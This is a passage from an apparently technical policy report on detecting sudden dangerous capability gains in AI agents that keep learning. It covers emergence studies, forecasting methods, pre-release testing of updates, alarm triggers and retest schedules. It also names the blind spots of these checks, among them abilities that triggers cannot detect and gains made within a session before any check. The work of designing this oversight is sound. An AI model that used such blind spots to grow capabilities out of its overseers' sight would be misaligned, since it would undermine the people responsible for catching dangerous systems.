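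The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone did not cause it. Each copy either learned to answer in the required format or did not, and the share that learned rose with the amount of relevant data. In a separate experiment on adding long numbers, the chance of success also rose mostly gradually with model size. A company that trains only one model at each size sees one random draw from each distribution, so a gradual change in the odds can look like a sudden threshold.

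If the operator trains the same update twice with different random settings, one copy may gain an ability that the other lacks. Testing a trial run is therefore not enough to approve the version that goes live, and testers have to examine the exact weights that the operator will release.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found real capability jumps within single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they followed 50 runs of the open Pythia models. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied between runs, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

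The leap coincided with changes in several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the gain. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the change could have taken hundreds of steps. The models also had fewer than 1 billion weights, and the tasks were simple.

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. A model's performance can change abruptly even when no single part of it does. In controlled experiments, many attention heads improved gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump.

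### Forecasting a jump

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a model that is too weak to show it otherwise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when stronger models would gain the ability without fine-tuning:

1. Take several checkpoints of a weak model that perform no better than chance on a task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data for that task.
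3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which accuracy begins to rise. More data moves this point towards weaker models.
4. Extrapolate the trend down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

They fitted the results with two formulas:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

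Snell and colleagues used only checkpoints with 3 billion weights to predict when larger models would begin to succeed. Their forecasts worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times as much on school mathematics, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times as much on two other language tests. A company that retests after every fourfold increase in compute would get about one interval's warning at best.

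The method is harder to use on a live product. Reinforcement learning leaves the base model's pretraining loss unchanged, so the operator can't use that loss to extrapolate. The operator could instead fine-tune a copy of the live model at each full assessment and record how many examples the copy needs to learn a hazardous task. If the number fell from 1,000 in January to 100 in July, the live model would probably be much closer to gaining the ability. This adaptation is untested, and it creates dangerous copies that need strict security. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

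Another approach is to look for an internal change that comes before the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models on an artificial language and tracked an attention head that looks back one token. Researchers already knew that models form this head before they learn to continue repeated sequences. Tracking it gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on training loss.

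Howe then set the rule in advance and applied it to new models. It predicted the right interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different language. But in a language where the same head was useful for another purpose, the rule raised false alarms in all 10 runs that could not learn the ability. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in behaviour.

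Howe knew which ability to expect and which mechanism came before it. An operator would need to know the same things about a model's ability to plan an attack or design a pathogen. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from researchers who examined a finished model and then looked back through its checkpoints.

### Jumps in a model that keeps learning

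Most research on sudden capability jumps compares models of different sizes or follows a model through its initial training. There is less evidence about models that keep learning after that, and the closest experiments use reinforcement learning.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in an invented puzzle language. At first, the model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up that rewarded partly correct programs, the researchers rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. At 768 attempts a step, the plateau lasted about 345,000 attempts. A company that spread this training over weekly updates of 50 steps might see almost no improvement for nine weeks.

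Partial credit was an incomplete warning of a capability jump. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on partial credit alone, that score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. On a harder group of puzzles, partial credit rose modestly but the model never solved one. Operators who see partial scores rise should look more closely, but they cannot infer when success will follow. A flat partial score also does not rule out a later jump.

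*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such plateaus. Practice on short tasks keeps improving skills that longer tasks also require, but the longer tasks yield almost no reward until those skills are good enough. The plateau lasts longer when the gap in difficulty is larger.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the odds of a jump before training. Small models played puzzles in which a key usually opened a chest, but sometimes a different tool was needed. The models had to learn to switch tools after the key failed several times. Of 210 runs where the original model rarely switched, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine types of obstacle, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

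The algorithm makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in reward within that group. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. With G groups of N attempts and a success rate of p per attempt, the expected number of useful groups is roughly

G × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 useful groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80.

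Suppose the invented company's next update includes 2,000 groups of eight attempts at security tasks, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of exploit in 0.2% of attempts. The expected number of useful groups is about 32, which gave close to even odds in the puzzle experiments. Yet a probe of 400 attempts has a 45% chance of showing no successes, so testers could miss a success rate that is high enough for training to amplify.

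The company cannot adopt 35 as its limit, because the largest of these models had only 85 million weights and the number of groups needed changed with the learning rate, training method and model size. But the calculation shows why testers should make many more attempts at tasks on which an update will train the model heavily.

### One missing piece

Suppose an attack has five stages. The agent succeeds at each of four stages 95% of the time, but at the other only 5% of the time, because it loses track of its progress. It completes 4% of attacks (0.95⁴ × 0.05). Perfecting the four strong stages would increase this to only 5%, while improving the weak stage to 90% would increase it to 73%. The record-keeping procedure that the invented company's agent saves in week 30 could cause this kind of jump.

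Testers can measure the possible jump in advance by completing the weak stage for the agent. If the agent then completes 81% of attacks (0.95⁴), the operator knows that one tool, prompt or saved procedure could take it over the threshold. The operator can strengthen safeguards before that happens and look for entries that would let the agent complete the weak stage itself.

Sometimes an instruction alone is enough to cause a jump in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

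A model can also combine skills that it has never practised together. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate examples for rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity and other features. On several combinations that it had never practised, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It still failed almost completely on problems that needed a new kind of solution. An operator who waits to retest until customers request a hazardous combination may therefore find that the agent can already do it.

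### Small differences and separate end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues take two further obstacles from the study of dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of an agent differ by 0.1 percentage points on some skill and the difference doubles every week, they will be 10 points apart in less than seven weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks. Beyond some point, prediction becomes impractical even if the operator knows exactly how the agent learns.

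A system can also have several attractors, or states towards which it tends to settle. For example, one copy of an agent might save a successful procedure early, retrieve it often and build most of its later skills on it, while another copy might save a different procedure first and develop different skills. Test runs that all settle in one state don't cover the others, so an operator should also test a sample of copies that have learned from real customers. If 5% of those copies have settled in a dangerous state, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing all of them.

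A learning system may have either problem, both or neither. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat which of these applies as a question for experiments. They note that showing a problem is absent is much harder than proving it exists, which a single example can do. They suggest making systems easier to forecast by using update rules that shrink small differences, checking new learning before it takes effect, and adding circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning.

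### Holding back weight updates

If the operator tests each weight update before release, an abrupt gain is no more dangerous than a slow one, as long as the tests detect it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends updating the model offline, then testing it on old and new tasks, and deploying it only if it meets criteria set in advance. For hazardous abilities, those criteria need a maximum score as well as the usual minimum.

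Large jumps are the easiest to stop. Suppose the invented company holds back any update that passes at least 16 of 50 probe items, when the reference state passes 20% on average. A version with a true pass rate of 60% would almost never get through. A version at 35% would get through 28% of the time, and CUSUM could then detect the increase over the following weeks.

The company must not keep resubmitting a blocked update until it passes. The version at 35% would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in three separate tries. If testers suspect a false alarm, they should run more items and add the results to the first set.

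Frequent updates make these checks more expensive. At $62.50 a probe, checks on a five-hour cycle would cost about $110,000 a year and block around 54 unchanged versions by chance. Cursor's Tab model is updated even more often, which would leave little time for long test tasks. If a blocked update needs a full assessment that takes two weeks, a company on a five-hour cycle would miss 67 releases unless it could continue training from the last approved version.

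*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accepts slower improvement in exchange for such checks, and suggests stricter ones for powerful tools than for read-only access. It also recommends staged releases. A "canary" release gives the new version to a few users, who could misuse any hazardous ability it has. In a "shadow" release, the new version works on copies of real requests but users never receive its answers, so the operator can study it without that risk.

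### Memory written during use

An agent's new memories are harder to hold back for testing because much of their value comes from immediate use. A customer who corrects the agent in the morning expects it to remember the correction that afternoon. Releasing new entries in one tested batch a week would delay each by 3.5 days on average, and the agent would repeat mistakes in the meantime.

The operator can limit delays by holding back only some entries. A customer's preferred date format could take effect at once, while a new procedure for using security tools waits for a probe. Until then, the agent could use the procedure only with the customer who helped create it, or only with read-only tools.

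But these limits do not prevent the first use. In week 30, the agent works out its record-keeping procedure during a job and could complete a long attack with it before saving anything. Quarantine only keeps the procedure out of other sessions. To prevent the first use, the operator would have to limit what the agent can do within a session, for example by requiring approval before it runs an exploit.

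### Jumps larger than the safety margin

An operator can also set its alarm below the capability threshold, to leave time for a full assessment. This fails if the ability passes both levels between two checks. For example, the threshold might be 50% success on the 20-step attack and the alarm 30%. An update that raises reliability per step from 90% to 97% would then raise success from 12% to 54%, past both levels at once.

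By the formula, 30% success corresponds to a per-step reliability of 94.2% and 50% success to 96.6%, so the 20-point margin in success is only 2.4 points of reliability. An operator could set the alarm at 90% reliability instead, but measuring that level with a standard error of one point would take about 900 independently scored steps. The right size for the margin depends on how harmful delays and false alarms would be, which the next section covers.

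A modest margin is not enough when one weak stage is holding an agent back. In the five-stage example, the agent's score rose from 4% to 73% after it improved at one stage. A better warning level for such an agent is the score it gets when testers complete the weak stage for it.

### Jumps that give no warning

Operators still cannot detect some jumps in advance. They cannot forecast an abrupt change in training if nobody knows its internal precursor and partial scores stay flat. They also cannot measure the effect of a missing piece that no tester has thought to supply. In a chaotic system, forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon, and a stable state that no test run has reached can go unnoticed until a deployed copy settles into it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will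 make them easier to forecast.

An operator can stop a dangerous weight update without having predicted it, by testing the finished update before release. But this test detects gains only in the abilities it covers, so a gain that carried over into another hazardous field could go undetected until the next full assessment.

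## Setting how sensitive a trigger should be

To balance late detection against false alarms, an operator must estimate roughly how often crossings happen and how much harm an undetected one does. Engineers have long faced the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed.

### The best interval for a fixed schedule

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, uses the example of a standby generator. If it breaks while idle, nobody finds out until the next inspection or power cut. A crossing can go unnoticed in the same way, because the AI system keeps doing its ordinary work.

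Let C be the cost of a full assessment, λ the chance of a crossing per year, and L the expected loss for each year that a crossing goes undetected. With assessments T years apart, a crossing goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the yearly cost is

C/T + λLT/2

The first term is the cost of testing and the second is the expected loss. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2C/(λL))

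Suppose the invented company's assessment still costs $200,000, the yearly chance of a crossing is 0.2, and L is $50 million (for example, a 1% chance per year of a $5 billion disaster). The best interval is then √(400,000/10,000,000) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Testing and expected losses each come to $1 million a year. Testing every 13 weeks would raise the total from $2 million to $2.05 million, and testing every 26 weeks would raise it to $2.9 million.

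The formula is an approximation that holds when a crossing in any one interval is unlikely. The chapter's exact equation shortens the interval by only about half a day here. If each assessment catches only 80% of crossings, the best interval falls to 8.5 weeks. How long the assessment takes doesn't affect the best interval, but two weeks of testing adds about $385,000 a year in expected losses on any schedule.

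The chance of a crossing can also change over time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats the frequency of checks as continuously variable. When the loss grows in proportion to the delay, the company can use the same formula with the current value of λ. If an assessment finds the agent close to the threshold and the company raises its estimate of λ from 0.2 to 0.8, the next assessment should come after five weeks instead of ten.

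### When the inputs are guesses

An operator can at least get a quote for C. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the most basic of its four levels of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. With the same λ and L, a cost of $300,000 to $600,000 gives intervals of 13 to 18 weeks, and $1 million gives 23 weeks. These audits cover a company's practices as well as its models.

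Running tests is expensive even without the audit. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent benchmarks once. Running every test eight times to get reliable results would cost roughly $320,000.

λ and L are guesses. The table shows how the best interval changes if the company's figures are wrong, and what it would lose by keeping its ten-week schedule.

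| True values | Best interval | Extra yearly cost of testing every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10 weeks | None |
| λ or L ten times higher | 3.3 weeks | $4.7 million |
| λ or L ten times lower | 33 weeks | $0.5 million |
| Both ten times higher | 1 week | $81 million |
| Both ten times lower | 2 years | $0.8 million |

The best interval depends on the square root of each guess, so a tenfold error in one guess changes the interval by a factor of only 3.2. Guessing too low does far more harm than guessing too high, so an operator who is unsure should use the higher figures. If the best interval is one week and the assessment takes two, no schedule is adequate, and the operator should either apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the system has crossed the threshold or stop the system from learning.

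### What an alarm is worth

Now suppose the company adds a weekly trigger. If a crossing has happened that week, the trigger fires 80% of the time. If not, it fires 5% of the time. A yearly chance of 0.2 is about 0.4% a week, so Bayes' rule gives these chances of a crossing:

after an alarm: (0.8 × 0.004) / (0.8 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.996) ≈ 6%

after silence: (0.2 × 0.004) / (0.2 × 0.004 + 0.95 × 0.996) ≈ 0.08%

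About 94% of alarms are therefore false. The company would get 2.6 false alarms a year, and running a full assessment after each one would cost a total of $520,000 a year.

A 6% chance can still justify an assessment. If P is the chance of a crossing and r is the time in years until the operator would otherwise discover it, assessing now saves an expected P × L × r. This exceeds the cost when

P > C/(L × r)

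If the next scheduled assessment is five weeks away, the break-even chance is 4%, so the company should test at once. With two weeks to go, the break-even chance is about 10%, and the company could wait. With 26 weeks to go, it is 0.8%.

The same calculation shows how strong the evidence must be to trigger the alarm. To raise the chance of a crossing from 0.4% to 4%, a result must be about ten times as likely after a crossing as without one. If L were $500 million, the break-even chance at five weeks would be 0.4%, the same as the chance before any evidence arrives, so any sign of a gain would justify an assessment. For a repeated probe, the operator sets the required strength of evidence through CUSUM's threshold, h.

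### Why a maximum interval is still necessary

A trigger that hasn't fired is less reassuring after a year than after a week, and how much less depends on why it misses one crossing in five. If it misses them by chance, it will probably catch them at the next check, and only 0.16% (0.2⁴) of crossings would remain undetected after four checks. But if one crossing in five involves an ability that the trigger cannot detect, further checks don't help, and the chance of an undetected crossing rises to about 4% after a year without the trigger firing and 14% after three years.

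The schedule now has to catch only the crossings in this blind spot, which happen at a rate of 0.04 a year. The interval formula gives √(400,000/2,000,000) = 0.45 years, or 23 weeks. A good trigger therefore lets the company more than double its maximum interval between retests, but the company still needs to set one.

If the 23 weeks are counted from the last full assessment, whatever prompted it, the whole arrangement costs about $1.2 million a year, compared with $2 million for the schedule alone. False alarms are partly useful because the assessments they set off can find crossings the trigger missed.

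The company could combine the schedule and the trigger in one rule by retesting whenever its estimated chance of an undetected crossing reaches 2%. The estimate would reach that level after about half a year without an alarm, or immediately after an alarm.

Structural engineers use a similar rule. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that inspecting a single component at regular intervals, or whenever its probability of failure reaches a fixed threshold, costs about the same as an optimal plan. But the engineers had a model of how the component deteriorates, and AI operators have no equally reliable model of how a system changes as it learns.

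### Combining several triggers

An operator that screens saved skills, runs probes, monitors usage and compares internals has four triggers. The table shows what happens under different rules if the triggers are independent and each has the same 80% and 5% rates.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Weekly false alarm rate | False alarms a year | Crossings caught | Chance of a crossing after an alarm |
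|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 5% | 2.6 | 80% | 6% |
| Any of four | 18.5% | 9.6 | 99.8% | 2% |
| At least two of four | 1.4% | 0.7 | 97% | About 20% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 0.1 | 64% | About 50% |

Retesting when any one of four triggers fires catches nearly everything, but a full assessment after every false alarm would cost $1.9 million a year. Holding the combined false alarm rate to 5% would mean lowering each trigger's rate to about 1.3%, which would make each trigger somewhat less sensitive.

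Requiring two of the four triggers to fire looks best in the table, but this rule depends more than the others on the triggers being independent. A new security customer could set off both the usage monitor and the screen for saved text in the same week, without any gain in the system's ability. If two triggers always gave false alarms together, the two-of-four rule would give false alarms in at least 5% of weeks.

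Several triggers can also miss the same crossing. If a system got better at biology by practising something else, a text screen, a usage monitor and a security probe could all miss the gain, so the true share of crossings caught could be well below 97%. Triggers that use different kinds of evidence are more valuable than extra versions of the same trigger.

Requiring two triggers before a retest would also be a mistake where one signal is already strong. If an agent passes several hazardous tasks that it failed hundreds of times in its reference state, the operator shouldn't wait for a second trigger from the usage data.

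### A cheaper test before the full assessment

The operator can use a mid-priced test to decide which alarms warrant fuller testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such test, the bottleneck assessment, which covers only the skills that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. In biology, testers might check whether the model can help novices carry out laboratory procedures. If it can, they may go on to a slower, more expensive test that simulates a large part of the threat with and without the model's help.

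Similarly, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a later version of a model shows a material gain on general tests, the company may run lighter versions of its hazard tests to confirm that the model is still below the relevant threshold.

Suppose the invented company's middle test costs $20,000, takes two days, and flags 90% of real crossings and 10% of false alarms. If an alarm has a 6% chance of being a real crossing, a positive result raises that chance to about 36%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.7%. With the any-of-four rule, the middle test would cut the yearly cost of false alarms from $1.9 million to about $400,000.

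With a single trigger, the middle test does little better than break even. It saves about $420,000 on false alarms, but it also wrongly clears one in ten of the crossings the trigger caught. Each of these would go undetected for about another 11 weeks, at an expected loss of about $11 million. With 0.016 such misses a year, the expected loss is about $180,000 a year. The company would also lose the unplanned full assessments that might have found crossings the trigger can't detect. A middle test should therefore be set to miss as few crossings as possible, even if it lets more false alarms through.

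### Losses that nobody can price

A serious objection to all these calculations is that L has no meaningful value for a catastrophe, because there may be no past cases to estimate it from and money cannot undo the harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, so companies could not learn from accidents as older industries did.

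Engineers have an alternative that needs no price. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, also looked for a checking time that keeps the chance of a broken generator during a power cut below a set limit. For an AI system, the equivalent of the power cut is the moment when somebody tries to misuse it. On a fixed schedule, the chance that the system is then above the threshold without anyone knowing is about λT/2. If the operator will tolerate a chance of ε, the longest acceptable interval is

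T = 2ε/λ

With λ at 0.2, the ten-week schedule means a 2% chance. A limit of 1% would require testing every five weeks, and a limit of 0.1% would require testing every four days. If the assessment takes two weeks, testing every four days is impossible, so the operator would have to test changes before release instead.

This method is more sensitive to errors in λ because it doesn't take a square root. If λ is really ten times higher than estimated, the interval has to be ten times shorter. The method also implies a dollar value for the loss, even if nobody states one. A 1% limit means testing every five weeks, and the cost formula gives that same interval when L is $200 million, so an operator who chooses the limit is acting as if that were the loss. Still, a government or the public can debate a tolerable chance of harm without first agreeing on what a catastrophe costs.

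Most AI companies have published neither figure. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closest on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability it would accept. For a $200 billion disaster, the $50 million used above corresponds to a 1 in 4,000 chance per year.

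### Alert levels and safety buffers

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious capability levels, because an alarm at those levels would come too late. The alert thresholds are meant to show when a model may reach such a level before the next assessment. The company calls the gap between an alert threshold and the capability level a "safety buffer", and says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

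Stelling and colleagues criticised the previous version of the framework for not explaining what the buffer is or how it determines how often to test. They gave the company 10% for its commitments on testing frequency. The passage on alert thresholds in the April 2026 version doesn't specify the buffer's size either.

An operator can calculate one if capability grows steadily. Suppose it doubles every d months, checks are T months apart, and the full assessment and new safeguards take another t months. The alert level should then be no higher than

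capability threshold / 2^((T + t)/d)

For example, the threshold might be a time horizon of 40 hours on cyberattack tasks, with the horizon doubling every four months. With a check every three months and one month to respond, the alert level would be 20 hours, one doubling below the threshold. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 1.5, the alert level should fall to about 13 hours. If the doubling time also shrank to two months, it should fall to just under 7 hours. This buffer would not cover a sudden jump. Publishing the calculation would let outsiders check the assumptions.

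*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for setting alert levels low. In its model, danger rises along a scale from 0 to 10, and testers have some chance of detecting it at each level. The chance of missing a crossing of the threshold depends on how much testing covers the levels above it. In one example, the threshold is 5 and testing becomes sparse above 6, which leaves a 40% chance of missing the crossing. By the paper's formula, lowering the threshold to 4 would cut this to about 25%. If the threshold is above the point where testing drops off, the chance exceeds 80%.

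The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so lowering the threshold has no downside in the model. In practice, a lower threshold triggers more alerts for systems that are still far from dangerous. Google DeepMind may therefore update the alert threshold if an AI model sets off an alert but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Doing this once is reasonable, because an alert that is always on gives no information. But a company that raised the threshold after every alert would gradually use up the buffer. To prevent this, it could raise the threshold only after a full assessment, and only to a level set by a formula it had published in advance.

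### Who sets the threshold

A developer pays the whole cost of an assessment, but other people would bear most of the harm from a missed crossing. If the invented company expected to pay only 1% of the losses, it would use $500,000 for L instead of $50 million. Even an honest calculation would then give a best interval of two years instead of ten weeks, which is far too long for everyone else.

Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that delays can lose customers to a rival. Bova and colleagues also list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. Staff facing a deadline may dismiss a warning as a false positive and then work to justify doing so. This is easy because each alarm has a low chance of reflecting a real crossing. At a 6% chance per alarm, someone who dismisses one will usually be right, but after ten dismissals there is a 46% chance that they have ignored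 at least one real crossing.

Stelling and colleagues found little in the published frameworks to counter these incentives. Most of the 12 companies described thresholds in vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift". Under the framework versions the researchers assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic could judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so standards could fall across the industry. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its framework between the draft and the final version, and its Grok 4 scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but outsiders can no longer hold it to those thresholds.

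Publishing a number is not enough if the developer sets it too high, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring could not detect this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the update's new lower capability levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess models from those who develop them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside auditors to apply criteria set before the results are known. At its higher levels of assurance, auditors would take no payment from the companies they audit, and a certification would automatically weaken when the system changed materially.

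An outside body could also choose ε or the value of L and let the developer find the cheapest combination of tests that meets it. The developer knows more about its system and its costs, but it should not decide alone how much risk other people must accept.
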